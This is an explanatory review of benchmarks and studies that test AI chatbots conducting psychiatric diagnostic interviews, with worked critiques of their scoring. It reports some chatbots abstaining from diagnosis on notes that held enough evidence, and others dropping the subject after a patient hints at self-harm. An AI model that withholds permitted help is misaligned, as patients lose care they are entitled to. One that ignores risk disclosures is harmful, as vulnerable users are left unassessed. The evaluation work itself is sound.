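Some scoring systems instead weight omissions by severity. For a heart-failure consultation, *AIPatient Arena* (2026) counts failing to ask about allergies as a major omission and failing to assess mental status as a minor one. That may be sensible for heart failure, but mental status accounts for about half of the interview score in MentalHospital.

### Newer models, and lists that follow the diagnosis

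*DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 345 simulated patients covering 23 disorders. It measured how much of the evidence required for the model's final diagnosis was collected during the interview. This evidence includes symptoms, which count whether the patient confirms or denies them, as well as duration, impairment and other requirements.

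Shin and colleagues ran the test twice, using a different model each time to play the patient and judge the interviews. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.69 and 0.72, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.67 and 0.69. Both reached a diagnosis with roughly 30% of the required evidence still missing. No clinicians took the test, and the scores aren't comparable with MentalHospital's, so the results can't show whether newer models have closed the 13-point gap in interviewing.

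A list that depends on the interviewer's own conclusion can also give a high score to an interview that reaches the wrong diagnosis. The symptom-focused interviewer above would wrongly conclude that the woman has major depression, but would score 89% on that part of the list for having asked about eight of its nine symptoms. Shin and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, made a wrong but well-supported diagnosis in 30% of interviews, and Qwen3 235B did so in 19%.

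One disadvantage of interviewing without a list of symptoms is that someone reading the transcript can easily overlook the same topics as the interviewer. If nobody asked about mania and the volunteer didn't bring it up, the transcript contains no trace of it. This could have affected the ratings in a study by Mohammadi and colleagues, in which two psychologists read interviews that GPT-5.6 Terra, one of OpenAI's newer models, conducted with 101 human volunteers. They rated its diagnostic questioning 3.68 out of 5 when it had simple instructions and 3.53 when it also had a notepad, written interviewing guidance and reference material.

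### Leaving topics out on purpose

A good clinician may skip a question because earlier answers have made it pointless or because the patient is too upset to go on. This lowers coverage even though it reflects good judgment.

The results from *DIPSY* partly support this objection. With GPT-5.6 Terra as patient and judge, GPT-5.4 collected slightly more of the required evidence than Claude Sonnet 5 (0.73 against 0.69), but it took 15 turns compared with Claude's eight. Its diagnoses were also right slightly less often (73.9% against 75.9%). Llama 3.3 70B used 19 of the 20 turns allowed, collected less evidence than either and was right in only 41.5% of cases. The *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) limits the number of questions because benchmarks may favor models that ask more. In its non-emergency cases, models that asked more questions tended to score higher on history-taking, though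 some asked several and still scored poorly.

In MentalHospital, however, the experts had both the highest coverage and the highest rating for professional interviewing, 4.25 out of 5. A language model trained to imitate specialists' judgments gave the ratings, using criteria that reward clear aims and targeted clarification over the number of questions. The ratings didn't simply repeat the coverage scores, since QwQ-32B got the best rating of any model (3.72) with coverage of only 30.4%. It is also hard to believe that clinicians in routine practice deliberately left out all the anxiety disorders that free interviews miss.

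Better lists can allow for judgment about what is relevant to a patient. *MedConsultBench* (2026) checks only whether the model obtained the "minimally necessary information" before diagnosing. *TeleMedBench* (2026), which scores assessments and treatment plans, marks parts of its list as not applicable to a given patient, so omitting them doesn't lower the score. Both approaches need someone to decide in advance what each case requires.

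An interviewer can reasonably skip a question that the patient has already answered. A patient who has said he sleeps well doesn't need three more questions about sleep. But nothing a depressed woman says about her sleep, appetite or work can establish whether she has ever been manic.

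## Screening for other conditions and ruling them out

Clinicians use screening questions to tell similar disorders apart, such as major depression and bipolar disorder, and to find a second disorder, such as panic disorder in a patient with depression. Sometimes the answers are inconclusive, and the clinician should ask more questions or withhold a diagnosis. An interviewer can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another, because telling disorders apart requires narrowing a list of possibilities, while finding a second disorder requires checking for other conditions even after the main diagnosis is established. Most tests of doctor chatbots concern telling disorders apart, and few of them include clinicians as interviewers.

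### One question about past highs

Bipolar II disorder is easy to mistake for major depression. A person with bipolar II has had at least one episode of major depression and at least one of hypomania, but never a full mania. In DSM-5, hypomania must last at least four days, compared with a week for mania. It doesn't seriously disrupt the person's life, and some people get more done than usual. A past hypomanic episode rules out a diagnosis of major depressive disorder, even if the person has every symptom of depression.

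Questions about past highs help distinguish bipolar disorder from unipolar depression because patients with the two disorders tend to answer them differently. More questions about the depression itself help little. If 80% of patients with either disorder sleep badly during a depressive episode, for example, a report of bad sleep doesn't make bipolar disorder any more likely.

As an invented but plausible example, suppose 15% of patients who seek help for depression have bipolar disorder. When asked about past highs, 70% of those with bipolar disorder say "yes" (the question's sensitivity), and 90% of those without it say "no" (its specificity). Among 1,000 patients, 105 of the 150 with bipolar disorder would say "yes", as would 85 of the 850 without it.

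probability of bipolar disorder after a "yes" = 105 / (105 + 85) ≈ 55%

probability of bipolar disorder after a "no" = 45 / (45 + 765) ≈ 6%

If the interviewer never asks, the estimated chance of bipolar disorder stays at 15% for each patient, and diagnosing all 1,000 with major depression would be wrong for 150 of them. But a single question isn't enough for a diagnosis either, because almost half of the patients who said "yes" don't have bipolar disorder. Some of them may be remembering a period of ordinary happiness.

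If the interviewer asked those patients another equally accurate question, a second "yes" would raise the probability to about 90%, and a "no" would lower it to 29%, still nearly twice the starting figure. These figures hold only if the errors on the two questions are independent. They won't be if the second question rewords the first, since the patient will probably remember the same holiday. It helps to ask about something else, such as whether they needed less sleep or whether other people noticed a change.

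### How DIPSY follows an interview

Shin and colleagues designed *DIPSY* to measure both the evidence behind a final diagnosis and how doctor chatbots narrow down the possible diagnoses during the interview. Its 345 simulated patients cover 23 disorders, with five symptom profiles for each disorder and three life stories for each profile. The profiles come from *MentalBench* (2026), for which experts turned the DSM-5 text into a structured database of what each disorder requires and how it differs from others.

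Each patient opens with one symptom. Experts marked 25 of the database's 84 symptoms as unlikely reasons for seeing a doctor, including the inflated self-esteem of a manic episode. No patient opens with any of these, so the interviewer has to ask about them.

After each question, the software finds the one item in the hidden profile that the question is about and gives only that item to the model playing the patient, so the researchers can trace every disclosure to a question. If the profile contains nothing relevant, the patient may say they haven't noticed anything like that, or that they aren't sure. "I'm not sure" can't rule out a condition the way a clear "no" can, so ruling things out may be harder here than with a real patient who has never been hypomanic.

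Before each question, the doctor chatbot must list every diagnosis it still considers possible. It then asks about one thing or ends the interview with a single diagnosis. It has at most 20 turns, and it doesn't see the diagnostic criteria or the list of 23 disorders.

The researchers compare the chatbot's list with a reference set, which the software updates after every answer. A language model acting as judge first marks which symptoms the patient has confirmed or denied. If the patient denies a symptom that a disorder requires, the software removes that disorder. It sorts the others by how well they fit:

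- high likelihood: the patient has confirmed enough symptoms in every required group
- moderate likelihood: the patient has confirmed at least one required symptom, but not enough in every group
- low likelihood: the patient has confirmed only optional symptoms

The reference set consists of the disorders in the highest category that isn't empty, plus the disorder the patient really has.

Under these rules, a chatbot would lose points for sensibly keeping bipolar II on its list for a depressed patient who turns out not to have it. Once a patient has confirmed enough depressive symptoms, major depression has a high likelihood. Bipolar II also requires hypomanic symptoms, so for patients who don't have it, it stays in a lower category and drops out of the reference set, even if nobody has asked about hypomania.

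### Scoring the list and the questions

Suppose that after three answers the reference set contains major depression, persistent depressive disorder (a milder low mood that lasts for years), bipolar II and adjustment disorder (a reaction to a stressful event). The chatbot lists major depression, persistent depressive disorder and generalized anxiety disorder, so two diagnoses are on both lists.

precision = 2 / 3 ≈ 67%

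recall = 2 / 4 = 50%

Jaccard = 2 / 5 = 40%

Precision is the share of the chatbot's candidate diagnoses that are in the reference set, so it falls when the chatbot lists a diagnosis the evidence doesn't support. Recall is the share of the reference set that the chatbot lists, so it falls when the chatbot leaves out a plausible alternative. The Jaccard score is the number of diagnoses on both lists divided by the number of distinct diagnoses across the two, so both kinds of error lower it. These scores concern diagnoses, whereas the recall and precision that Chen and colleagues used in 2023 concern symptoms.

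The question-targeting score measures whether a question helps decide between the chatbot's candidate diagnoses. A symptom is relevant if one of those diagnoses requires it, or if it belongs to some but not all of them.

question-targeting score = (share of targeted symptoms that are relevant) × (1 − share the patient has already confirmed or denied)

If the candidate diagnoses are major depression and bipolar II, a first question about racing thoughts scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, while a repeated question about low mood scores 1 × (1 − 1) = 0.

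Shin and colleagues calculate this score from the chatbot's own list, so that a chatbot that lists the wrong conditions can still get credit for asking sensible questions about them. But it gets no credit for screening for a condition it hasn't listed. If it lists only major depression, a question about racing thoughts scores zero, because major depression doesn't require that symptom and no other condition is listed for comparison. Yet psychiatrists in the 2023 study asked this sort of question when they screened for mania. The score also counts only symptoms, so a question about how many days a high lasted will usually score zero, though the answer may decide whether it was hypomania.

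Two psychiatrists rated 397 of the candidate lists and 351 of the questions, taken from 46 interviews. Their list ratings correlated at 0.43 with the Jaccard score and their question ratings at 0.46 with the question-targeting score, so the scores reflect only part of what psychiatrists look for.

### Alternatives dropped too early

GPT-5.6 Terra played the patients and judged the interviews in the main run of the test, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did both in the second run.

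| | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of candidates | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Recall of candidates | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Jaccard | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Question-targeting score | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Turns | 15.1 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 19.4 | 11.5 |
| Evidence sufficiency | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
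| Correct diagnosis | 73.9% | 71.1% | 75.9% | 41.5% | 46.1% |
| Correct diagnosis, second run | 69.6% | 73.6% | 77.4% | 45.8% | 50.9% |

Four of the five models had higher precision than recall in the main run. Shin and colleagues conclude that most models exclude plausible disorders before they have the evidence to rule them out. GPT-5.4 was the exception, keeping more of the plausible alternatives but also more implausible ones.

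The pattern was weaker in the second run. Claude (0.69 against 0.60) and Llama (0.55 against 0.47) still had clearly higher precision than recall, but Gemini and Qwen were within 0.01 of equal. Low recall may mean that a chatbot dropped an alternative or never included it. Because the reference set always includes the patient's true disorder, recall can also fall when a chatbot omits that disorder before the patient has given any sign of it. However, the reference set often drops bipolar II early, so the results may understate how often chatbots do the same.

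Narrow lists did little obvious harm to accuracy. Claude kept the most selective list and was right most often in both runs. Among interviews that ended in the correct diagnosis, those with higher recall over the first three turns tended to finish slightly sooner. An increase in recall from 50% to 70% was associated with an interview about half a turn shorter.

However, this test favors chatbots that narrow the possibilities quickly. Each patient has exactly one disorder and fully meets its criteria, and the chatbot must finish with a single diagnosis. Real patients may have two disorders, or symptoms that don't quite meet the criteria for any.

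Asking more questions didn't reliably rule out more conditions. Llama conducted long interviews but had the lowest question-targeting score, and its list of possible conditions shrank more slowly than the better models' lists. GPT-5.4 had a milder form of this problem in an interview with a patient who had generalized anxiety disorder. Its list matched the reference set from the fifth turn, but it kept asking questions until the 20-turn limit, and many of the later ones didn't help separate the remaining candidates. Gemini correctly diagnosed another patient with the same disorder in seven turns.

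### Wrong diagnoses with evidence behind them

Evidence sufficiency, the measure of support for the chatbot's own diagnosis, is the average of a symptom score and one point for each other requirement that the chatbot's final checklist meets, such as duration or impairment. Required symptoms count double:

symptom score = (2 × required symptoms confirmed + optional symptoms confirmed) / (2 × all required symptoms + all optional symptoms)

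The main text of the paper describes denied symptoms as counting too, but this formula, from the appendix, includes only those the patient confirmed. The difference matters because few patients have every symptom of their disorder. Suppose major depression has two required symptoms, low mood and loss of interest, and seven optional ones. A patient with both required symptoms and four of the others would give a symptom score of 8 / 11 ≈ 0.73. If the checklist also shows sufficient duration and impairment, evidence sufficiency is

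(0.73 + 1 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.91

Even a flawless interview with this patient would score below 1. Some of the 30% of evidence that seemed to be missing from Claude's and Gemini's interviews may therefore be symptoms their patients never had.

Llama ended 30% of its interviews with a wrong but "supported" diagnosis, and these diagnoses made up about half of its errors. Shin and colleagues count a diagnosis as supported if its evidence sufficiency is at least 0.5. This threshold is low, because a chatbot could diagnose major depression without confirming any symptoms and still score 0.67 for duration and impairment.

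A lenient threshold is only part of the problem, as one of Qwen's interviews shows. The patient had bipolar II, but by the seventh turn Qwen had narrowed its list to major depression alone. At the ninth, the patient described taking on extra work and messaging other people with unprompted ideas, which suggested hypomania. Major depression was no longer in the reference set, but Qwen kept it as its only candidate and went on asking questions that confirmed it. Qwen then made it the final diagnosis, and evidence sufficiency was still 1.00, the highest possible score.

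In this case the interview had produced the clue, and another screening question would have helped only if Qwen had used the answer to revise its conclusion. *MentalBench*, which tests how models apply DSM-5 criteria to psychiatric cases, suggests that the difficulty lies partly in reasoning. Models often struggled to distinguish between disorders when several remained plausible.

No clinicians interviewed DIPSY's patients, so it is unknown whether psychiatrists would keep broader lists of possible diagnoses than Claude or revise them more readily than Qwen. Clinicians also settle on depression too early, as they did with German inpatients whose bipolar disorder was missed.

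### Finding a second disorder

When an interviewer is deciding between major depression and bipolar II, evidence for one diagnosis counts against the other. But a depressed patient can also have panic disorder, and establishing the depression does not rule it out. An interviewer who stops once only one candidate diagnosis remains has completed the task in DIPSY, but in practice would repeat a common failing of routine care. The Swedish clinicians' records, for example, hardly ever mentioned panic disorder.

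Researchers often leave out patients with more than one disorder. *MentalSeek-Dx* (2026) tests models on 712 real psychiatric records but excludes all such patients to keep the diagnostic labels clear. Collections of diagnostic dialogues have a similar gap. According to *From Medical Records to Diagnostic Dialogues* (2025), even MDD-5k, a set of 5,000 simulated Chinese dialogues covering more than 25 disorders, treats each disorder in isolation. A chatbot trained on such dialogues would get little practice in looking for a second disorder after finding the first.

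Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LingxiDiagBench*, do include patients with both depression and anxiety. They used records from the Shanghai Mental Health Center to generate 16,000 artificial patients and consultations with a realistic mix of ages and diagnoses. Doctor chatbots interviewed some of these patients, played by a language model, and a model then chose a diagnosis from the transcript. There were three versions of the task:

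| Task | Choices | Best accuracy after an interview |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way | depression or anxiety, with no comorbid patients | 92.3% |
| Four-way | depression, anxiety, mixed, or something else | 43.0% |
| Twelve-way | twelve categories, with up to two diagnoses per patient | 28.5% |

The paper's abstract presents the 43.0% as accuracy in recognizing comorbidity, but it is the accuracy for the whole four-way task. A chatbot would lose points for mistaking schizophrenia for anxiety just as it would for missing the anxiety in a depressed patient. The "mixed" option also included both patients who met the criteria for both disorders and patients whose symptoms fell short of the criteria for either. The published scores don't show how often chatbots found both disorders in patients who had them.

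The two-way score of 92% is also less certain than it looks. It is consistent with 48 correct answers out of only 52, and the models knew that every patient had either depression or anxiety. Telling the two apart is much harder when patients can have both or neither. Guessing would be right half the time with two equally common choices and a quarter of the time with four, but even allowing for that, the fall from 92% to 43% is large.

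Xu and colleagues also gave models fixed transcripts to diagnose, which helps separate their reasoning from their questioning. xAI's Grok-4.1-Fast had the best results in the harder interview tasks. On the four-way task, it scored 47.0% with fixed transcripts and 34.0% when it conducted its own interviews without guidance. Clinical guidelines and reference material raised its interview score to 43.0%. On the two-way task, it did slightly better with its own interviews (88.6% against 84.1%). Xu and colleagues attribute the losses in interviews to ineffective questioning.

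That explanation fits the four-way results, but a chatbot based on Qwen3-32B, rather than clinicians, conducted the interviews in the fixed transcripts, and the researchers then corrected inconsistencies. The interview scores are also consistent with a sample of about 200 patients, compared with 1,000 fixed transcripts, so one set of patients may have been harder to diagnose than the other.

Better questioning alone would not have solved the four-way task. On fixed transcripts of artificial consultations, the best method, a simple statistical program that counted words, scored 47.9%. On transcripts of real consultations, the best model scored 52.4%. Other language models rated the quality of the interviews, and their ratings correlated only moderately with diagnostic performance (0.43), so a chatbot could conduct what looked like a good interview and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

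MentalHospital seems better suited to a comparison with humans, because experts took the same test and 308 of its 1,193 cases are comorbid. However, Yang and colleagues don't separate the comorbid patients in their main results. Their score for specific disorders measures how close to the top of the list the correct diagnoses appear. If a patient has two equally important diagnoses and the doctor names only one, in first place, the usual version of this score gives

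1 / (1 + 1/log₂3) ≈ 0.61

Imagine a doctor who always names one correct diagnosis and never finds a second. With two diagnoses for every comorbid patient, the doctor's average across all the cases would be

(885 × 1 + 308 × 0.61) / 1,193 ≈ 90%

The human experts scored 83.2%, so a doctor who missed the second disorder in every comorbid case could, in principle, score higher. The experts may well be better than the models at finding comorbidity, but showing this would require a separate score for the 308 comorbid cases.

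### When to withhold a diagnosis

A clinician who has heard only about low mood should usually ask more before making a diagnosis. If no more information is available, it may be right not to make one. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) tests both decisions with Safe-Psych, a benchmark based on 1,048 real notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania.

They divided each note into up to five sections: presenting symptoms, psychiatric history, the psychiatrist's examination, psychological testing, and other relevant diagnoses. Two psychiatrists read each full note and decided whether it supported a diagnosis and, if so, which section first made one possible. A third settled disagreements about the diagnosis or whether the evidence was sufficient. The model should ask for more information before the section that first makes a diagnosis possible, and diagnose from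 that section on. If even the full note is insufficient, the model should ask for more until the last section and then abstain.

In one version of the test, models read the whole note with instructions to diagnose only if the evidence was sufficient and otherwise to abstain. GPT-5.4 still diagnosed 70.1% of the cases in which the psychiatrists considered the evidence insufficient, and it abstained in 14.5% of the cases in which they considered it sufficient. Mistral-3.1-24B, a smaller open model, diagnosed only 24.0% of the insufficient cases but abstained in 58.3% of the sufficient ones.

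Abstaining more often did not mean abstaining in the right cases. Only about 9% of the notes were insufficient, or about 90 in every 1,000.

| Per 1,000 notes | GPT-5.4 | Mistral-3.1-24B |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient notes it diagnosed anyway | 63 | 22 |
| Insufficient notes it abstained on | 27 | 68 |
| Sufficient notes it abstained on | 132 | 531 |
| Share of abstentions that were right | 17% | 11% |

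A model that abstained at random would be right to do so 9% of the time. Mistral's abstentions were correct only slightly more often, and most of GPT-5.4's were also unnecessary. A clinician would therefore learn little when either model abstained.

Psychiatrists don't always agree about this either. The two annotators gave the same answer on sufficiency for 90.4% of the notes, but mostly because so many notes were clearly sufficient. They agreed that about 9% were insufficient and disagreed on another 10%, so when at least one of them thought a note insufficient, the other agreed only about half the time. The standard used to measure the models' errors is therefore uncertain for the cases that matter most, the notes that may be insufficient.

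In another version, models received one section at a time. Unless prompted to ask for missing information, they made most of their diagnoses too early. When given only the presenting symptoms, GPT-5.4 asked for more information in about a quarter of the cases where it should have, Claude Opus 4.6 in over half, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in fewer than 10%. Early diagnoses were also less accurate than those made at the right time.

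Some of this haste is explained by the prompt, which told the models to provide a diagnosis and mentioned only that more information might become available. The scoring was also strict. A "provisional diagnosis" counted as a commitment unless the model also asked for something specific, though clinicians often write down a working diagnosis while they continue to investigate.

Presacan and colleagues then told the models to diagnose only when the evidence was sufficient and to ask for whatever was missing. Premature diagnoses became much less common, but the models also failed to diagnose many patients whose notes eventually contained enough evidence. Even when allowed more reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash still abstained in about 71% of cases with enough evidence. The two medical models, Med42 and MedGemma, were among the least accurate and often made diagnoses without enough evidence.

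The choice of notes may make early diagnosis look safer than it is. The researchers excluded admissions where the diagnosis on arrival differed from the one at discharge, because such differences might reflect substance use or administrative coding. But this would also exclude patients whose doctors changed the diagnosis as they learned more, for example after discovering a depressed patient's past hypomania.

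Bipolar disorder was one of the categories the models identified best, with accuracy of around 75%. Clinicians had already examined these patients and recorded their findings. Some patients were probably manic on admission, which is much easier to recognize than a hypomanic episode years earlier that the patient hasn't mentioned.

A doctor chatbot has to obtain that evidence itself, so the timing of the decision matters. Mohammadi and colleagues' system decides whether to withhold a diagnosis after the interview, when it can no longer question the patient. In Safe-Psych, the model can ask for more while information is still arriving, but it gets the next section of the same note whether it asks about past hypomania or requests a blood test.

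## Follow-up questions about what a symptom is like

In a pilot study at Johns Hopkins University, Shi and colleagues had a chatbot ask a simulated patient about thoughts of self-harm. The patient's answer included "I just get tired of everything sometimes." This might refer to an exhausting job, depression or a wish to be dead, and an interviewer can find out which only by asking a follow-up question.

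Besides duration, cause and manifestation, interviewers need to ask about severity, because the criteria for most disorders require distress or impairment. They also need to ask about risk when an answer suggests danger.

| Kind | Possible question | What the answer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | How long have you felt like this? | Whether it has lasted the two weeks that major depression requires |
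| Cause | Did anything change around the time it started? | Whether a death, a new medicine or overwork might explain it |
| Manifestation | What is a day like when you're tired of everything? | Whether the patient is sleepy, has lost interest in things or can't see a future |
| Severity | What has it stopped you from doing? | Whether it impairs work or relationships |
| Risk | Do you ever wish you were dead, or think about killing yourself? | Whether the patient is in danger, and how urgently they need help |

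Some disorders need a longer list of follow-up questions. *AnchorSIPS* (2026) is a dataset of artificial interviews about early signs of psychosis. When a patient reports such a sign, the planned follow-ups first cover what the experience is like and an example, then how often it happens, how it has changed over time, how real it seems, how much it bothers the patient, how it affects daily life and what else might explain it. One artificial patient reports losing their train of thought and, when asked follow-up questions, says that this happens a few times a week and interferes with concentration.

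### Detecting a symptom and characterizing it

Characterizing a symptom goes beyond detecting that the patient has it to finding out what form it takes, how serious it is and what it means. Most coverage scores reward detection, so a chatbot can score well by getting a "yes" on each topic and moving on.

The clearest evidence that chatbots are worse at characterizing a symptom than at detecting it comes from tests on suicide risk. Spring Health, a mental health company, developed VERA-MH, in which one language model plays a user, a chatbot responds and another model judges the conversation. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) reports early results in which Claude Opus followed best practice for detecting risk in 85.7% of conversations. When rating whether Claude Opus asked clear, direct questions about the risk, the judge marked 34.3% of its conversations as neutral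 or a missed opportunity. All three chatbots tested did best at validating the user's feelings. However, Claude Opus was also the judge, and an early version of the judge matched clinicians' ratings of questions about risk only 41% of the time.

A later version agreed better with clinicians. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in 90 simulated conversations. In half of them, the judge found a high potential for harm because the chatbot hadn't established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. When the judge and the clinicians disagreed on this point, the judge was more often the lenient one. The standard was also low, since a single clear question could meet it. But these were general-purpose chatbots, and nobody had told them to conduct a diagnostic interview.

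### The Johns Hopkins pilot

Shi and colleagues compared clinicians with a chatbot that also had to conduct interviews. Of the 21 people who agreed to take part, 12 finished the study and seven (four psychiatrists and three psychologists) met the criteria for inclusion. The researchers dropped one of the seven clinicians' sessions because no other clinician had interviewed that patient. This left six sessions with two simulated patients. GPT-4o interviewed both patients five times each.

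The clinicians had 20 minutes and sent between 14 and 37 messages. The researchers allotted the chatbot the average number of messages that clinicians had sent to the same patient, 26 for one and 29 for the other. Each patient's profile contained a safety concern, such as a high risk of self-harm. The patients would not disclose thoughts of self-harm without direct and careful questioning.

After the interview, the clinicians filled in a form about the patient's background and any safety concerns. To compare the two groups on equal terms, the researchers had GPT-4o fill in the same form from each transcript, including the clinicians'.

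| | Clinicians | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Positive background facts elicited | 7 of 18 (38.9%) | 22 of 25 (88.0%) |
| Answers inferred without asking | 5 of 18 (27.8%) | 21 of 37 (56.8%) |
| Interviews that identified the safety concern | 3 of 6 (50.0%) | 9 of 10 (90.0%) |
| Identified concerns with qualifying detail | 2 of 3 (66.7%) | 3 of 9 (33.3%) |

The patient who was tired of everything had also said "not really" and promised not to do anything. GPT-4o then asked about concentration and decisions. In six of its ten interviews, it changed the subject after a disclosure without acknowledging it, and in another it acknowledged the disclosure before changing the subject. It followed up in only two interviews, asking about earlier episodes in one and whether the patient had the means for self-harm in the other. In the remaining interview, it never asked about safety.

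A clinician who got a similar evasive answer from the same patient kept asking about the subject for six turns, covering loss of pleasure, the patient's outlook, passive suicidal thoughts (wishing to be dead without planning to act), hopelessness and finally means of suicide. When the patient said it was hard to explain, the clinician asked again directly. These questions help distinguish a person who is worn out from one in immediate danger.

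Clinicians also followed up with remarks instead of questions. One remarked that the patient couldn't fight their way out of the numbness, and the patient disclosed more in response than they had to the previous question. About 9% of the clinicians' messages contained no question, while every message from the chatbot contained one.

About 77% of the chatbot's questions began like yes-or-no questions, compared with 34% of the clinicians'. Yet a language model classified more of the chatbot's questions as inviting elaboration (41% against 27%). This mismatch comes from questions such as whether the patient had ever spoken to a doctor about their anxiety or was seeking support for the first time. Patients can answer such questions in three words, so they probably don't have the advantage Roter and Hall found for open questions.

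### Why the chatbot covered more

The coverage score counted only the ten background facts. One short question can establish each fact, so the chatbot could ask about all ten and have at least 16 messages left. Six turns on suicidal thoughts take up more than a fifth of an average interview but don't raise this score.

The time limit probably hurt the clinicians too. Intakes at Johns Hopkins routinely last more than an hour, so clinicians with only 20 minutes had to choose what to leave out. The chatbot also fit more questions into the same number of messages, because it tended to ask two things at once. Its messages averaged 22 words, compared with 16 for the clinicians.

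The 49-point lead also depends on only five positive facts across the two patient profiles, since each patient was interviewed five times and there were 25 chances in total to elicit such a fact. A different pair of patients could have produced a much smaller gap, or a larger one.

The inferred answers were all negative. If an interview never covered cannabis, for instance, the form might still show that the patient didn't use it. Such guesses were nearly always right (95% for the chatbot and 100% for clinicians) because "no" is the usual answer to these questions. Guessing "no" about past mania would be dangerous, because the guess would be wrong for every patient who had bipolar disorder. GPT-4o filled in the forms used for the comparison, so some of the guessing may come from how it read the transcripts and not from the interviewers.

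### Six sessions and an old model

The safety results are less favorable to clinicians than the last row of the table suggests. It leaves out the interviews in which nobody identified the concern. As a share of all interviews, the two groups were almost equal:

clinicians: 2 / 6 ≈ 33%

GPT-4o: 3 / 10 = 30%

The two interviewers were thus about equally likely to notice a patient's safety concern and explore it. The difference in the last row could also be due to chance. Five of the 12 identified concerns came with qualifying detail, and if those five had been spread at random over the 12, the clinicians would have had at least two of them about 36% of the time.

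The transcripts are stronger evidence than these percentages. GPT-4o got credit for qualifying detail in three interviews but followed up on a disclosure in only two, so in at least one the patient must have supplied the detail without a follow-up. It changed the subject in seven of the ten interviews, which is a clear pattern, at least for this model with these two patients. But the same model conducted all ten interviews, so they don't count as evidence from ten different interviewers.

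Shi and colleagues point out that Johns Hopkins staff can use GPT-4o in a secure system approved for patient information, so it was a realistic choice for a hospital. But it dates from 2024, and newer models may behave differently. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in September 2026, using 2,550 scripted conversations in which a user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then repeatedly refused suggestions to seek outside help. The chatbots asked about the user's safety in 72.6% of their first replies. After the refusals began, the rate ranged from 2.0% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 100% for Claude Opus 5.5, and was 97.0% for GPT-6 Sol.

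Several current chatbots would therefore be much less likely to drop the subject after an explicit disclosure. The Johns Hopkins patient was evasive, which is harder to handle. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the company mpathic tested models on 300 role plays designed by clinicians and found that the models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which are older than most of those Nepal and colleagues tested.

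A chatbot can also repeat a safety question without following up on the user's answer. In the script that Nepal and colleagues used, the user gives several reasons for refusing help, including that nobody will understand them. A natural follow-up would be to ask why they believe that. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to get outside help, only 173 (2.0%) asked what was keeping them from getting it.

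Ordinary diagnostic questions have the same problem. In one interview that Shin and colleagues analyzed, a patient with generalized anxiety disorder described uncontrollable worry in the first turn, and GPT-5.4 asked about it again in the fourth turn. It could have asked what the patient worried about, or what the worry kept them from doing.

### Walk-in patients and a hidden human

Follow-up questions may work better or worse on simulated patients than on real ones. *A Comparative Analysis of Information Gathering by Chatbots, Questionnaires, and Humans* (Li, Tauseef and colleagues, 2025) studied 45 real patients waiting at a walk-in clinic near Toronto. All expected to exchange typed messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned 16 to a chatbot based on GPT-4, 13 to a fixed questionnaire and 16 to a hidden human operator, who was one of two licensed healthcare professionals.

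The chatbot and the human operators had to collect answers to the same 15 questions about symptoms and medical history. They had the same instructions, which let them add, skip, reword or reorder questions. Two researchers then judged whether each answer was clear, detailed, informative and relevant, and counted it as unsatisfactory if it failed on any of these.

| | GPT-4 chatbot | Human operators |
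|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions in total | 9 | 48 |
| Unsatisfactory first answers followed up | 8 of 37 (21.6%) | 22 of 41 (53.7%) |
| Unclear answers never followed up | 19 of 20 (95.0%) | 6 of 15 (40.0%) |
| Answers lacking detail never followed up | 18 of 26 (69.2%) | 4 of 19 (21.0%) |
| Satisfactory answers in the end | 88.2% | 92.1% |

The chatbot's prompt included an instruction to follow up on vague answers, so a missing instruction can't explain its low numbers. It also followed up inconsistently. When two patients answered "yes" to a question about personal or family history of mental illness, it asked one for more detail and learned of depression, anxiety and BPD (usually short for borderline personality disorder), but it didn't ask the other.

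Medical knowledge helped the human operators recognize when an answer needed clarifying. When a patient mentioned taking "the pill", which could mean almost any tablet, the operator asked whether this was an oral contraceptive and then how long the patient had been taking it. When another patient reported skin problems, excess hair, headaches and sensitivity to noise, the operator suggested going through them one by one. The chatbot tended to treat several complaints as one. When a patient reported brown patches on the face, loss of balance after a car accident, constant body pain, depression and anxiety, it asked for a single discomfort score for all of these and got a 6. It then asked how long the patches and balance problems had lasted and accepted "2 years" for both.

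Despite the large difference in follow-up questions, the final share of satisfactory answers differed by only about four percentage points. Only the difference between the human operators and the fixed questionnaire (79.7%) was statistically significant. But the score did not count improvements to answers that were already satisfactory, and 26 of the operators' 48 follow-ups made such improvements. For example, one patient said their lower back pain was severe after standing for a while. The operator asked whether it also hurt at rest and learned that it hurt on waking too.

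A more serious weakness is that the chatbot asked no follow-up questions about the symptoms that had brought patients to the clinic. All its follow-ups concerned medical history, such as medication, surgery and family illness. One patient said they had expected "more profound questions about my reason for being here".

Li and colleagues provide better evidence than the Johns Hopkins pilot that clinicians follow up more than chatbots do, because the patients were real, assignment was random, and the human and chatbot interviews were both typed. But the study is small, with only two people conducting the human interviews, and it tested a model even older than GPT-4o.

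### Whether sympathy replaces questions

Chatbots often respond to distress with sympathy, which may take the place of a useful question. The MentalHospital exchange about strange sounds seems to support this. GPT-5.5 immediately asked what the sounds were like. Qwen3-14B first called the experience frightening and exhausting and told the patient they didn't have to face it alone, then asked to hear more.

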